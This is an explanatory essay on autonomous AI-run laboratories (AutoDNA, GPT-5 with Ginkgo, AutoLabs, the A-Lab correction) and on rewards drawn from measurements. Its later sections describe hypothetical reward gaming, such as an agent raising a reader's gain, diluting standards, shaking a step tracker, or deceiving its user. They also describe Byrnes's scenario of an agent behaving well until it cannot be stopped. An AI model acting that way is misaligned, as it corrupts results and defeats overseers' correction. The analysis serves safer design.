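The code-writing agent reads the instruments' manuals and turns each function into an "atomic service", a short piece of code with a plain-language description. A thermal cycler, which heats and cools tubes, becomes two services, one to set the temperature and one to start the machine. When the team removed these descriptions, the agent wrote only general pseudocode that no instrument could run.

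In an early trial, a user asked for a standard test for particular DNA or RNA sequences. Without being asked, the code-writing agent added a command to close the tubes so that the liquid wouldn't evaporate. It also found and corrected an error in its own code, which had left out a transfer of reagents and would have made the machines heat and measure empty wells. The final readings for eight samples were statistically equivalent to those from manual work.

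#### Improving a synthesis

A harder test was to make DNA with enzymes, which add one letter at a time to a growing strand. If each addition succeeds with probability *y*, the share of strands that are complete after *n* letters is

yⁿ

AutoDNA's agents first compared two washing liquids, which gave yields of 93.0% and 94.0% per letter. They then added a surfactant (a soap-like substance) and increased the amounts of enzyme, building blocks, and the cobalt chloride that the enzyme needs. The yield rose to 98.0%. For an eight-letter strand, raising the yield per letter from 93% to 98% increases the share of complete strands from 56% to 85%. The agents next tried a shorter reaction time, saw the yield fall to 97.8%, and stopped.

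A separate analysis of the finished process gave an average of 97.7% per letter, which Wu and colleagues call comparable to the best result people had reached by hand. The agents had access to the literature, so matching a published optimum tests their competence more than their ability to make discoveries. The rate is still low for long strands, since only about 10% of 100-letter strands would be complete.

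Most of the errors were missing letters. The team suspects that the tiny magnetic beads that hold the strands during washing clumped together. The enzyme can't reach strands inside a clump, so those strands miss a letter. The agents adjusted the chemistry but did not fix the clumping.

#### The storage test

AutoDNA also wrote a sentence into DNA and read it back. The agents converted the text into DNA letters, made the strands, stored them, sequenced them and decoded the result. In the version published in *Nature*, this took 11,382 instrument operations and recovered the text without error, according to 中村's *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (2026).

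In the preprint's run, the system took 162.9 hours to write and read the 46-byte sentence, or about three and a half hours per byte. It used 78 strands of eight letters each. Four letters gave the strand's position in the text, three held data and one helped to correct errors. Four letters can label 4⁴ = 256 strands, and three letters hold 6 bits, so the scheme could store at most 192 bytes. The system is too slow and holds too little to be useful for storage, but the test showed that it could coordinate 25 instruments through thousands of steps in the right order for almost a week.

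#### Running several jobs at once

The *Nature* paper reports that AutoDNA ran concurrent protocols 3.2 times faster, according to Freedom Bunker's *China's New 'AutoDNA' AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026). The preprint attributes such a gain to the scheduler. When the agents had several similar procedures to try, the scheduler put their tubes in a row so that one movement of a multi-channel pipette could fill them all. This cut the time from 1,435 minutes, when the procedures ran one after another, to 399 minutes, a 3.6-fold speedup.

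With three users who wanted different experiments, the time fell only from 473 minutes to 304, a 1.6-fold speedup. One experiment needed a heater that another was using, so the agent saved time by rewriting the code to use a thermal cycler, which can also hold a steady temperature. The speedup in a shared laboratory thus depends a good deal on how similar its jobs are, so a single multiplier can't describe it.

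In its medical test, AutoDNA identified and validated KRAS G13D, a mutation that doctors had detected in a patient. KRAS is a gene involved in many cancers, and G13D changes one building block of the protein it encodes. Finding a known mutation shows that the workflow can handle clinical material. A diagnostic laboratory would also need to know how often the system misses the mutation or reports one that isn't there, and measuring this takes many samples with and without the mutation.

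People built and connected the laboratory, and they still restock the reagents and consumables and maintain the equipment. 中村 points out that the system has been shown only to run particular experiments with equipment prepared for them.

### GPT-5 and cell-free protein synthesis

AutoDNA's synthesis campaign needed only a few rounds, whereas OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company, gave a language model a very large number of trials. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory and asked the model to make a protein more cheaply.

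The method was cell-free protein synthesis, in which technicians break cells open and use the contents, called lysate, to make protein, instead of growing living cells. They add DNA that encodes the desired protein, along with salts, energy sources and building blocks. Here the protein fluoresced green, so a plate reader could measure how much each well had made by its glow.

GPT-5 designed whole 384-well plates. Each plate held 78 recipes in four copies, plus standards and controls. Software checked every design against a fixed schema that covered the layout, controls, allowed volumes and available reagents. Ginkgo's machines then mixed the ingredients, incubated the plates and measured them, and GPT-5 received the results as a text file. The campaign had six rounds and lasted six months.

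| Round | Plates | Recipes | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started with no example recipes or results |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Some reagents that GPT-5 had asked for |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Different DNA design, better lysate, internet access, data-analysis tools, the best competing paper |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Similar approach to round 3 |
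| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Different scoring method |

The paper gives the total as 29,527 recipes, although these rounds add up to 28,008. Other sources, such as Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, give a figure of more than 36,000. That figure may include repeats, since the 480 plates had room for 37,440.

#### Where the saving came from

The baseline recipe, from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford, cost $698 per gram of protein and produced 2.39 grams per litre. The best new recipe cost $422 per gram, or 40% less, and produced 3.04 grams per litre.

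The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of reaction divided by the grams it produces. Jewett's recipe cost $1,676 per litre. The new one cost about $1,283 per litre ($422 per gram × 3.04 grams per litre), or 23% less. Roughly half of the saving per gram therefore came from a cheaper mixture and half from a higher yield.

OpenAI also publicised a 57% cut in the cost of reagents, from $60 to $26 a gram, which accounts for only $34 of the $276 saved. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the baseline cost, and the best recipe used less of both, cutting lysate from 30% of the volume to 25% and the concentration of DNA by about 40%.

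GPT-5's share of the improvement is harder to determine. Performance jumped in round 3, just after people had changed the DNA design and improved the lysate, and GPT-5 had gained better tools and the text of the competing paper. All of these could have helped. The headline comparison also uses the cost and yield that Jewett's group published, so it includes any benefit from Ginkgo's own lysate and DNA. Running the old recipe with the new materials, on the same plates, would separate the effect of the recipe from that of the materials. As with PoLARIS, judging the choice of trials would also require a baseline, such as Bayesian optimisation with the same 480 plates.

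There is some evidence that GPT-5 contributed chemical knowledge. Before it received the competing paper, it identified the molecules that supply energy as a major expense and suggested cheaper ingredients that the reaction could convert into them. Several of these ingredients were also important in Jewett's recipe. But GPT-5 also suggested enzymes that were not commercially available.

#### Small wells and larger tubes

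The $422 result comes from 2-millilitre tubes, while the agent's designs ran in the tiny wells of a 384-well plate. Yields are several times higher in the tubes, where more oxygen probably reaches the liquid. Recipes can also rank differently in tubes and wells. The cheapest recipe made 3.04 grams per litre in tubes and 0.29 in wells, while another of the six best made less in tubes (2.77) but more in wells (0.78).

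The wells were therefore useful for screening out weak recipes but poor for ranking the best ones. In round 3, Ginkgo's staff selected a varied group of promising recipes and tested them in tubes by hand. Six recipes cost between $422 and $470 a gram in tubes, all well below the baseline, so the result doesn't depend on a single lucky measurement.

People in this study loaded plates and also fixed problems with the stock solutions. Early on, GPT-5 flagged the differences between supposedly identical wells, whose standard deviation was more than 40% of their average. Staff worked at the bench to find out which stocks were responsible. They diluted some so that the machines could dispense larger, more accurate volumes, and changed others that were forming solid particles. The typical variation fell to 17%.

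Jewett told Scientific American that the result was "a pretty big deal". The study had not been peer reviewed when Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) covered it in June. In that story, Ginkgo's founders stressed that people still have to supply the right questions and constraints.

### Hypotheses about yeast at Chalmers

The goal of the GPT-5 campaign was a recipe with a higher yield, which can be found without explaining why it works. A group at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, which includes Adam's lead scientist Ross King, instead used language-model agents to propose biological hypotheses.

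The agents worked with a logic program that learns patterns from existing yeast data, and with fixed vocabularies and experimental constraints. These restrict what the language model can propose, making incoherent suggestions less likely. The software produced 1,933 candidate hypotheses, and five amino acids were tested in an automated cell-culture system.

The hypotheses concerned interactions, so testing one requires four cultures: one with neither substance, one with each alone, and one with both. Suppose spermine, a substance found in most cells, cuts growth to 70% of normal, and an amino acid alone cuts it to 90%. If the two acted independently, growth with both would be 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%. A result of 40% would suggest that each makes the other more harmful. (These numbers are invented.)

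The Chalmers team found an interaction of this kind between spermine and glutamate. Another amino acid, aminoadipate, partly protected yeast from formic acid. Both are laboratory findings on questions that software generated, and in that respect they are closer to Adam's work than making a protein more cheaply is. But they cover a small part of the 1,933 candidate hypotheses, so they can't show how many of the rest are true. The team could estimate that by testing a random sample as well as the hypotheses that look most promising.

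### AutoLabs and tests of laboratory skill

All three systems depend on turning an intention into exact instructions. Panapitiya and colleagues, at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, studied that step separately. Their system, AutoLabs, turns an English description into a file for the Big Kahuna, a large liquid handler. A supervising agent assigns other agents to clarify the request, calculate amounts, arrange the vials and add heating or stirring. Another agent then checks the procedure for mistakes.

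One test request shows why this is difficult. A chemist asks for electrolyte solutions with three salts, specifying "6 compositions with salt 1 and 2" and 12 with salt 3. The quoted phrase could mean six vials that contain both salts, or six vials for each. Later in the request, the chemist asks for six concentrations of an additive for each amount of salt, so the second reading is right and the robot needs 24 vials in total. The additive comes as a 1% solution. To get 0.4% in 500 microlitres, the robot needs 200 microlitres of that solution and 300 of plain solvent. To get 1%, it needs 500 microlitres of the solution and no plain solvent.

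The team tested 20 configurations of the system on five experiments, from eight calibration samples to timed syntheses on several plates. The configurations differed in the model, the number of agents, the tools for calculation and the method of checking. The researchers compared each generated procedure with one that people had written, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

*P* is the share of the generated steps that are correct, and *R* is the share of the reference steps that appear in the agent's output. If the reference has 20 steps and the agent writes 20, of which 18 match, *P*, *R* and F1 are all 0.9.

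The choice of model mattered most. On complex tasks, using the reasoning model o3-mini instead of GPT-4o cut errors in chemical amounts by more than 85%. The best o3-mini configurations scored above 0.89 on the hardest syntheses. Such a score can still mean two wrong steps in a 20-step procedure, and one may be enough to ruin the experiment. Both models are now old, so current ones might do considerably better.

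PNNL's robot carried out two of the five experiments in full. For the other three, the evidence comes from written procedures. AutoLabs's "self-correction" also happens before the run. The agent rereads and revises its text, but it doesn't use a measurement to choose the next experiment.

A person has to approve each AutoLabs procedure. This matters because the language model receives the robot's limits as written instructions, which the paper acknowledges it may not follow. In the last step, ordinary code translates the procedure into the robot's file format, because the team found that fixed rules did this perfectly. Ginkgo's system uses such rules more widely, with a schema that rejects a bad plate before any machine receives it.

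The Shanghai AI Laboratory and MGI Tech, which makes sequencing and laboratory-automation equipment, have introduced BioLab Bench, a broader test of automated laboratory work, along with ProtoPilot, their system for writing procedures and revising them after feedback. The developers also carried out some of ProtoPilot's procedures in a laboratory, and sequencing confirmed some of the DNA products. Laboratory products are stronger evidence than agreement with a written reference, because a procedure can differ from an expert's and still work, or match it almost completely and fail. Results from groups that built neither the test nor the system would help.

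### Comparing the four systems

| | AutoDNA | GPT-5 and Ginkgo | Chalmers | AutoLabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal | A user, in a typed request | Researchers at both companies | The researchers | A user, in a typed request |
| Who chose the trials | Language-model agents | GPT-5, from reagents that people supplied | Software proposed them, and five amino acids reached the laboratory | The user, while agents worked out the steps |
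| Who handled the materials | Robots, with people restocking and maintaining them | Robots, with people preparing and loading reagents and doing some tests by hand | Automated cell-culture equipment | A liquid handler, for the two experiments that ran in full |
| What the team measured | Yield and accuracy of DNA, and the glow of test samples | Amount of protein, and from it the cost per gram | Growth and chemical contents of yeast | Agreement with a procedure that people wrote |
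| Independent repeat | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The last row matters because automated laboratories can produce large numbers of wrong results. An early paper from the A-Lab needed a correction after outside researchers questioned the new materials it reported, as Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* recounts. (The next section returns to that case.) AutoDNA's team has released its code and data, so others can check the analysis, but repeating the experiments would take a similar set of instruments. The protein recipe is easier to repeat because a competent laboratory could mix it by hand in an afternoon, although its own lysate might give a different yield.

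### Why handling materials is still hard

Robots succeed in these laboratories partly because people have already removed most of the difficult handling. Ginkgo's machines work with plates of a standard size in known positions. These are much easier to handle than loose glassware on a bench because an arm can pick one up without having to recognise it.

**Transparent vessels.** Many depth cameras project a pattern of infrared light and calculate distance from the pattern that returns. Glass lets some of the light through and reflects some elsewhere, so the camera may measure the table behind a beaker instead of the beaker. Liquids bend light, so water seen from straight above looks shallower than it is by a factor of 1.33. The bottom of a vessel under 40 millimetres of water appears to be 30 millimetres below the surface. A robot that lowered a pipette to the apparent bottom would stop 10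 millimetres too high and could leave part of the sample behind.

**Powders.** A pipette can measure water by volume because a microlitre of water always weighs about the same. Powder packs loosely or tightly, clumps when damp and sticks to plastic through static electricity. If its density varies between 0.4 and 0.6 grams per millilitre, a scoop that holds 10 microlitres delivers anything from 4 to 6 milligrams. A machine can tap out a little powder, weigh it and repeat, but this takes time, and each powder behaves differently. Most biology laboratories avoid the problem by having a person dissolve the powders in advance. Preparing reagents therefore includes some of the work that is hardest to automate, although accounts of Ginkgo's laboratory make it sound like a minor chore.

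**Viscous liquids.** For smooth flow through a narrow tube, the volume that passes each second is

Q = πr⁴ΔP / (8ηL)

where *r* is the radius of the tube, *L* its length, ΔP the pressure difference and η the viscosity, a measure of how strongly the liquid resists flowing. Glycerol, a common ingredient in enzyme solutions, is about 1,400 times as viscous as water at room temperature. A tip that fills with water in one second would take more than 20 minutes to fill with pure glycerol at the same pressure. If the robot lifts the tip too early, it takes too little liquid, then draws in air. A tip twice as wide fills 16 times faster, though it measures small volumes less precisely. Ginkgo used different dispensers according to the volume and viscosity of each ingredient, and Genentech's trial with Claude also needed a much lower speed for a protein solution than for water.

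A procedure with thousands of steps needs extremely reliable handling unless the system can recover from some failures. If any failure ends the run and failures are independent, the chance of finishing *n* operations is (1 − p)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance that each one fails. For an even chance of completing AutoDNA's 11,382 operations, *p* can be no more than about one in 16,000.

A robot can easily recover from dropping a tip by picking up a new one, because the sample hasn't changed. A spill is much harder to recover from. If the arm knocks a tube and half of its 500 microlitres runs across a plate, the inventory software still lists 500, so later steps may draw in air. Some wells on the plate now contain extra liquid, but their readings may look normal. The agent would have to notice the spill, work out which samples it reached, discard them, clean the surface and change every later step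 that depends on them. Few laboratories have sensors that provide all the information this requires.

*Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, contamination and sample mix-ups among the persistent problems of biological experiments. A review, *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, describes an automated system from 2022 that grew and handled human-type retinal cells for extended periods without contaminating them. Preventing contamination is a different skill from dealing with it afterwards, however. Carnegie Mellon's test of six faults also tested prevention, since the system stopped before anything moved. A laboratory could test recovery by spilling coloured water on a plate during a practice run, then counting how many spoiled wells the agent keeps and how many good ones it throws away.

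## Rewards taken from measurements

If a spill ruins the sample in a well, the instrument can still give a normal-looking reading, and an agent that learns from readings will learn from that one too. This is a problem for Silver and Sutton's proposal, which bases the agent's rewards on measurements.

### The argument for grounded rewards

Silver and Sutton start from the usual way of training a chatbot, in which a person rates the model's proposals before anyone has tried them. Their case against using these ratings as rewards has three steps:

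- An agent rewarded by a person's advance judgement can't discover strategies that the person fails to appreciate.
- A measurement of the consequences doesn't depend on whether anyone appreciated the strategy.
- An agent that is meant to go beyond human knowledge should therefore get its reward from measurements.

Suppose the invented reactor's agent proposes running at 130 °C with a new solvent. The chemist rates the idea 2 out of 10 because the old solvent turned to tar at that temperature. An agent trained on the ratings will stop proposing it, even if the true yield would have been 80%. The claim about human judgement is right in a case like this, but Silver and Sutton overstate it when they call the resulting ceiling "impenetrable". People often recognise good ideas they would never have had, and a chemist who doubts a recipe can still approve a cheap trial of it.

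People can also supply grounded rewards if they judge a result after it occurs rather than before. In the essay's example, someone tastes a cake and reports whether it was good.

A measured reward still depends partly on human choices. The instrument would record an 80% yield whatever the chemist expected, but people chose to reward yield and wrote the software that calculates it from the detector's signal. If a recipe makes a valuable substance that the software can't identify, the agent gets no credit for it. A measured reward is therefore better suited to finding new ways of making a known product than to finding an unknown one.

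The essay's example of a stronger material fits the argument badly because its measurements come from a simulator. The simulator calculates strength from equations that people wrote, before anyone has made the material, so its score resembles an expert's prediction. If a metal is strong for a reason missing from the equations, the agent won't find out. Pulling a real bar until it breaks would show its strength whatever the reason.

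Even if both claims were true, the conclusion would follow only if the measurement still reflected the goal after an agent had worked hard to improve the measurement. Silver and Sutton write that the world offers plenty of signals, including yields, costs, error rates and energy consumption. But any of these can improve without bringing the goal closer, even when the agent's action caused the improvement.

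### Four ways a measured reward fails

The measured quantity may be only a proxy for the goal, and maximizing it can then work against the goal. Suppose the agent is rewarded for the reactor's yield, which counts only how much of the first liquid becomes product. With equal amounts of both liquids, the yield is 60%. With ten times as much of the second liquid, more of the first one reacts, and the yield rises to 90%. The agent earns a higher reward, but if each liquid costs $1 a unit, the laboratory's cost per unit of product rises from 2 / 0.6 = $3.33 to 11 / 0.9 = $12.22.

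The reading itself may be wrong. Suppose 10% of each sample stays in the detector and mixes with the next one. A recipe with an actual yield of 30% will be measured at 35% if it follows one that yields 80%, and at 28% if it follows one that yields 10%. Its score then depends on which recipe was measured before it. A sample mix-up can do more damage. If someone loads a 96-well plate the wrong way round, the reader measures every well correctly, but the software records the first recipe's result under the last recipe, the second's under the second-to-last, and so on.

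These faults, like slow sensor drift, trigger no equipment error and leave all the numbers looking plausible, so laboratories have to plan ahead to catch them. An empty well should give no signal, so a signal there suggests contamination. A bright standard in one corner shows which way round the plate is, and a barcode scan at each transfer can catch swapped tubes. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* argues that instruments should report evidence of each step in a form that software can check, and that people should verify the results.

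Software can also misinterpret an accurate measurement. Suppose the reactor's detector measures how much light the liquid absorbs, and an unwanted by-product absorbs the same colour as the product. A run that makes 40% product and 25% by-product then scores 65%, so the agent will learn to make more of the by-product.

An agent may raise its reward by changing the reading instead of the thing being measured. Suppose an agent is rewarded for the glow of a protein and also controls the plate reader's gain, which sets how strongly the reader amplifies light. Doubling the gain doubles the reward without making any more protein. A simple trial-and-error program could discover this by accident, since it only has to try a higher gain and keep what works. Dividing each reading by that of a standard on the same plate would remove the advantage, because the gain affects both. But if the agent also dispenses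 the standard, it could still raise its reward by diluting the standard.

### The error from choosing the best

Even an honest instrument with purely random errors can mislead an agent that picks the highest reading. Suppose 100 recipes all truly yield 50%, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The chance that all 100 readings fall below a given value is

Φ(z)¹⁰⁰

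where z is that value's distance above 50%, in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the chance that one reading falls below it. This equals one half when z is about 2.46, so the highest reading is as likely as not to exceed 59.8%. Its average is slightly higher, at 50 + 2.51 × 4 ≈ 60%. The laboratory appears to have gained 10 points by choosing among identical recipes.

The exaggeration grows with the number of recipes:

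| Recipes tested once each | Average highest reading |
|---|---|
| 10 | 56.2% |
| 100 | 60.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.0% |
| 10,000 | 65.4% |

A faster laboratory will therefore report more impressive results even if it has discovered nothing.

Repeating the winning recipe corrects the error, as long as the laboratory excludes the reading that made it the winner. Four fresh runs will average about 50%, with a standard error of 4 / √4 = 2 points. If the laboratory instead runs the recipe three more times and includes the original 60%, the average is (60 + 3 × 50) / 4 = 52.5%, which is still too high. Running all 100 recipes four times would take 400 runs, and the best average would still be about 55%, because the laboratory would again be picking the recipe with the luckiest readings.

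In practice, some recipes really are better than others. Suppose their true yields have a standard deviation of 3 points around 50%. The readings then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, and the best of 100 averages about 62.5%. On average, only 3² / 5² = 36% of a reading's distance from 50% is real, so the winner's true yield is about

50 + 0.36 × 12.5 = 54.5%

The winning recipe is good, but its reading is 8 points too high. A surrogate model that includes the detector's noise corrects this error automatically if the noise estimate is correct.

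A badly designed reward can encourage an agent to exploit measurement error. If the agent earns a reward for each new highest reading, it can repeat a recipe whose true value is 50% until error produces a reading of 60% or more, which takes about 160 runs on average. The agent in the colour-mixing trial did something similar by repeating near-identical mixtures. Rewarding the average of several fresh runs removes most of this incentive.

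### The A-Lab's 41 materials

The best-known dispute over an automated laboratory's results concerns the analysis of measurements from the A-Lab in Berkeley. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The paper is now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, but the original title ended in "novel materials".

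The targets were crystals that calculations predicted to be stable or nearly so. Software trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make each one from powders. Robots weighed, mixed and heated the powders, then ground the product and placed it in an X-ray machine. If no recipe gave a product that was more than half target crystal, another program used the results to choose new recipes. The estimated share of the target therefore acted much like a reward, because it determined whether the laboratory tried more recipes.

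The estimate came from X-ray diffraction. X-rays reflect strongly from a crystal at angles that depend on the distance *d* between its layers of atoms:

λ = 2d sin θ

With a wavelength λ of 0.154 nanometres and layers 0.28 nanometres apart, θ is about 16°. The machine records a peak at twice that angle, 32°. Each compound has its own set of peaks, and a mixture shows several sets on top of each other.

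A neural network identified the likely compounds. Another program then checked them by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystals until its calculated diffraction pattern matches the measured one. The A-Lab team had trained this program by reinforcement learning to minimize the difference between the two patterns. Even when the difference is small, another model may fit the measured pattern equally well.

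#### The criticism

Within days, Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, publicly questioned the analysis. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he also wrote to *Nature* that some of the models were completely different from the measured patterns. Palgrave then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others to re-examine all the claimed materials, including two that the A-Lab had made with human help. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concludes that none of the 43 materials was new.

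Some of the fits were poor. Palgrave told Chemistry World (2024) that the refinement was at a "completely novice human level". In other cases, known compounds or mixtures of them explained the pattern better than the target did. A few products were what the A-Lab claimed, but other chemists had already reported them.

The most common problem was disorder. Suppose a predicted crystal has two metals in alternating layers, while a known compound has the same metals scattered at random over the same positions. Alternation doubles the repeat distance from 0.28 to 0.56 nanometres, which, by the formula above, should add a peak near 16°. If that peak is missing, the sample is probably the known compound. But if the two metals have nearly the same number of electrons, the peak may be too weak to see, and X-rays can't distinguish the two structures. The database of predictions contained only ordered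 crystals, because disorder is hard to calculate. Leeman and colleagues think that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds.

They also object to looking only for evidence that confirms a discovery. Someone who claims a new material has to show that known compounds, including leftover ingredients, can't explain the pattern equally well. A program that checks only whether the target fits will report finding it too often. The risk is greater when the target's structure is less symmetrical, because a model of that structure has more adjustable parameters and can fit more patterns.

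#### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the A-Lab project, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. He presented more data and argued that it confirmed the laboratory had made the compounds. Chemistry World reports that he accepted that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement on these samples". He wrote that his team had aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, not to match a person.

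Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published an *Author Correction* in *Nature* in January 2026, more than two years after the original paper. They wrote that "novel" meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform and "not necessarily new to science". They also removed one compound because the A-Lab's training data had included it by mistake. They re-analysed the X-ray patterns of the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirming 36 and finding 4 inconclusive. Independent reviewers checked this work. The success rate fell from 71% (41 of 58) to 63% (36 of 57).

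The correction withdraws the claim that the A-Lab had discovered dozens of new materials, a claim Palgrave first attacked. The two sides still disagree about what the A-Lab made. Szymanski and colleagues count a target as made even if its atoms are partly disordered, while Leeman and colleagues may count the same powder as an already known compound. The re-analysis does contradict the critics' claim that the A-Lab had misidentified the vast majority of its products. But the re-analysis used the original X-ray patterns, so measuring the powders' composition by another method would be stronger evidence.

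The case casts doubt on the idea that measurements give an agent direct access to the facts. The dispute was about how to interpret the X-ray patterns, and the A-Lab had acted on its own interpretation for 17 days. When its software wrongly counts a target as made, the laboratory stops looking for a better recipe. The A-Lab also kept a database of 88 reactions between pairs of substances and skipped recipes whose results it predicted from them, so one misidentified substance could rule out recipes that nobody had tried.

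The laboratory is still useful. Its robots carried out 353 experiments with difficult powders, and the active-learning program improved the yield for nine targets, six of which the first recipes had failed to produce. Those counts also depend on X-ray analysis, but claiming a discovery takes much better evidence than ranking recipes roughly right, which is all a program has to do to be helpful.

### Correcting the reward from above

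Silver and Sutton's answer to a badly chosen reward is to let people adjust it. A neural network would combine measurements into a reward suited to the user's goal, and the user's reactions would then change the combination. They call this bi-level optimisation. In a simple version, the reward is a weighted sum of measurements m₁, m₂ and so on:

R = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

At the lower level, the agent looks for the policy that earns the most reward with the current weights. At the upper level, the system changes the weights to make the user more satisfied with the results, so a few reactions from the user could guide thousands of experiments.

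This would work well for the wasteful reactor. The reward could be the yield minus *w* points for each unit of the second liquid. At first *w* is 0, so the agent prefers the ten-unit recipe (90 points) to the one-unit recipe (60 points). The chemist complains about the cost, and the system raises *w* to 5. The ten-unit recipe now scores 90 − 50 = 40 and the one-unit recipe 60 − 5 = 55, so the agent switches. Any *w* above 3.33 would have made it switch.

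The correction depends on the user noticing that something is wrong. The A-Lab's own team was pleased with its results in November 2023, so their feedback would have rewarded the faulty analysis. Outside crystallographers found the problem. Feedback about satisfaction also brings back some of the limit that Silver and Sutton wanted to escape, since a user who doesn't understand a strange but valuable result may rate it poorly. The limit is looser than before because the user can see what the strategy achieved.

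Silver and Sutton also present this kind of correction as a safety benefit. They use the thought experiment of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. They argue that if the agent's reward were adjustable, people's concern would lead to a change in its goal before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", meaning that an AI might not pursue exactly what people intend.

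### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on aligning reinforcement-learning agents, thinks this greatly understates the problem. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he agrees that powerful future AI will probably learn from experience, but argues that the proposed rewards would produce agents that are indifferent to people and cooperate only while it benefits them.

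Byrnes gives the example of a fitness agent whose reward depends on the steps recorded by a wearable tracker. The agent can take the tracker and attach it to a paint shaker. If the reward also includes the user's feedback, the agent can manipulate that too, by pressuring or deceiving the user into approving.

He then considers the two-level system, which he pictures as choosing weights for a hundred measurements. He argues that if every possible set of weights would lead a powerful agent to do something dangerous, a clever method of choosing among them doesn't help. He also thinks correction by trial and error will eventually fail. Today, engineers who see an agent misbehave can turn it off and change the reward, but a sufficiently capable agent would expect this and plan around it, for example by behaving well until nobody could stop it.

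The objection applies even if the reward is perfect. Many agents choose plans using a learned value function, whose estimate of future reward can be wrong for a plan the agent has never tried. A bad result will correct the estimate afterwards, but not if the plan has already disabled the correction.

To argue that every set of weights is dangerous, Byrnes gives examples and challenges readers to propose a reward he can't break. This isn't a proof, and he thinks a safe reward function probably exists, although nobody has found it. But Silver and Sutton want to give agents long-term goals and a lot of freedom, so they need a reason to expect their method to find a safe reward, and their essay doesn't give one. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says he doesn't claim to have the answers and that much more research is needed.

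A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the post replies that developers may have to solve most reward cheating anyway, because an agent that fakes its results isn't much use. Companies would then have the tools for alignment before they had very powerful agents. Byrnes partly agrees, and expects ordinary debugging to keep working on systems like the language models of 2025. Another commenter answers that such fixes can work in every case developers test and still fail in more extreme ones.

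For scientific instruments, a better response is to limit what the agent can do. An agent that can only choose a temperature between 60 and 100 °C cannot threaten the chemist or edit its own reward, however much it would gain by doing so. If separate equipment takes the final measurement and the task ends after a day, the agent has little opportunity for manipulation. The proxy and the interpretation of patterns in the data can still be wrong, but people can find these errors and repeat the experiment.

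Byrnes accepts that short-term goals might reduce the danger, but points out that they give up long-term planning, which Silver and Sutton consider a main advantage of their approach. He also notes that some of Silver's colleagues at DeepMind study how to prevent agents from using effective strategies that people don't understand. The reply therefore works for a reactor with a fixed range of temperatures, but much less well for an agent that can choose its own methods and spends years trying to lower the world's carbon dioxide levels.

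## Preventing damage and injury while an agent acts

An agent that can only set temperatures between 60 and 100 °C can't edit its own reward, but the reactor can still burst. If the tube clogs at 80 °C and the pump keeps running, the pressure rises until something breaks.

An agent that runs laboratory instruments can't learn to avoid accidents by having them, because a burst tube or a burned hand can't be undone. AlphaZero could learn from losing because it could always start a new game. People may also be too slow to step in. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, gives the example of a method that heats a material above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds.

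### Safe steps in a dangerous order

Some reactions give off heat that speeds them up, so chemists add one ingredient slowly to let the cooling keep up. Suppose a reaction would warm the mixture by 120 °C if no heat escaped, and the cooler can offset 6 °C a minute. If the reaction is spread evenly over 30 minutes, it adds 4 °C a minute before cooling, which the cooler can handle. If everything goes in at once and reacts within two minutes, the cooler offsets only 12 of the 120 °C.

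A limit on how fast the agent may add an ingredient doesn't fully prevent a dangerous reaction. In a cold vessel the reaction may hardly start, so the ingredient builds up. If the agent then warms the vessel to an ordinary working temperature, the built-up ingredient reacts all at once, even though the addition and the warming were each within their limits.

A robotic arm's movement can also be safe at one point in a procedure and damaging at another. *Safe-SDL* describes how a pipette should approach a tube by moving sideways into position and then down, and leave by moving up and then sideways. If the arm moves sideways before it lifts, it snaps the tip or drags the tube out of its rack, although the same movement is safe when the pipette is raised.

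Software that checks commands one at a time can catch these errors only if it also uses the state of the equipment. For the arm, a rule could allow sideways movement only when the tip is above the rim of the tube. The vessel is harder to check, because the software has to calculate how much unreacted ingredient is left.

### Why a limit on the average is not enough

Reinforcement learning has a standard way to include safety, called a constrained Markov decision process. The agent receives a cost C as well as a reward R after each action, and the problem is to

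maximise E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

subject to E[C₁ + γC₂ + γ²C₃ + …] ≤ d

where E is the average over everything that might happen and *d* is the limit. Many versions discount the cost like the reward, as here, so a burst tube many runs from now counts for much less than one today.

Even without discounting, the constraint applies to an average. Suppose the tube bursts at 10 bar and the designers limit the average pressure to 5 bar. A policy that runs the reactor at 3 bar nine times and at 15 bar once averages 4.2 bar, so it satisfies the constraint even though the 15-bar run bursts the tube.

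The designers could instead set the cost to 1 for a burst and 0 otherwise, and limit its average to 0.01 per run. This limit allows each run a 1% chance of a burst. Over 120 runs, as many as PoLARIS made in 12 hours, the chance of at least one burst is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%. To keep the risk for the whole campaign at 1%, the risk per run must be about one in 12,000. Confirming that by trial would take about 36,000 runs without a burst.

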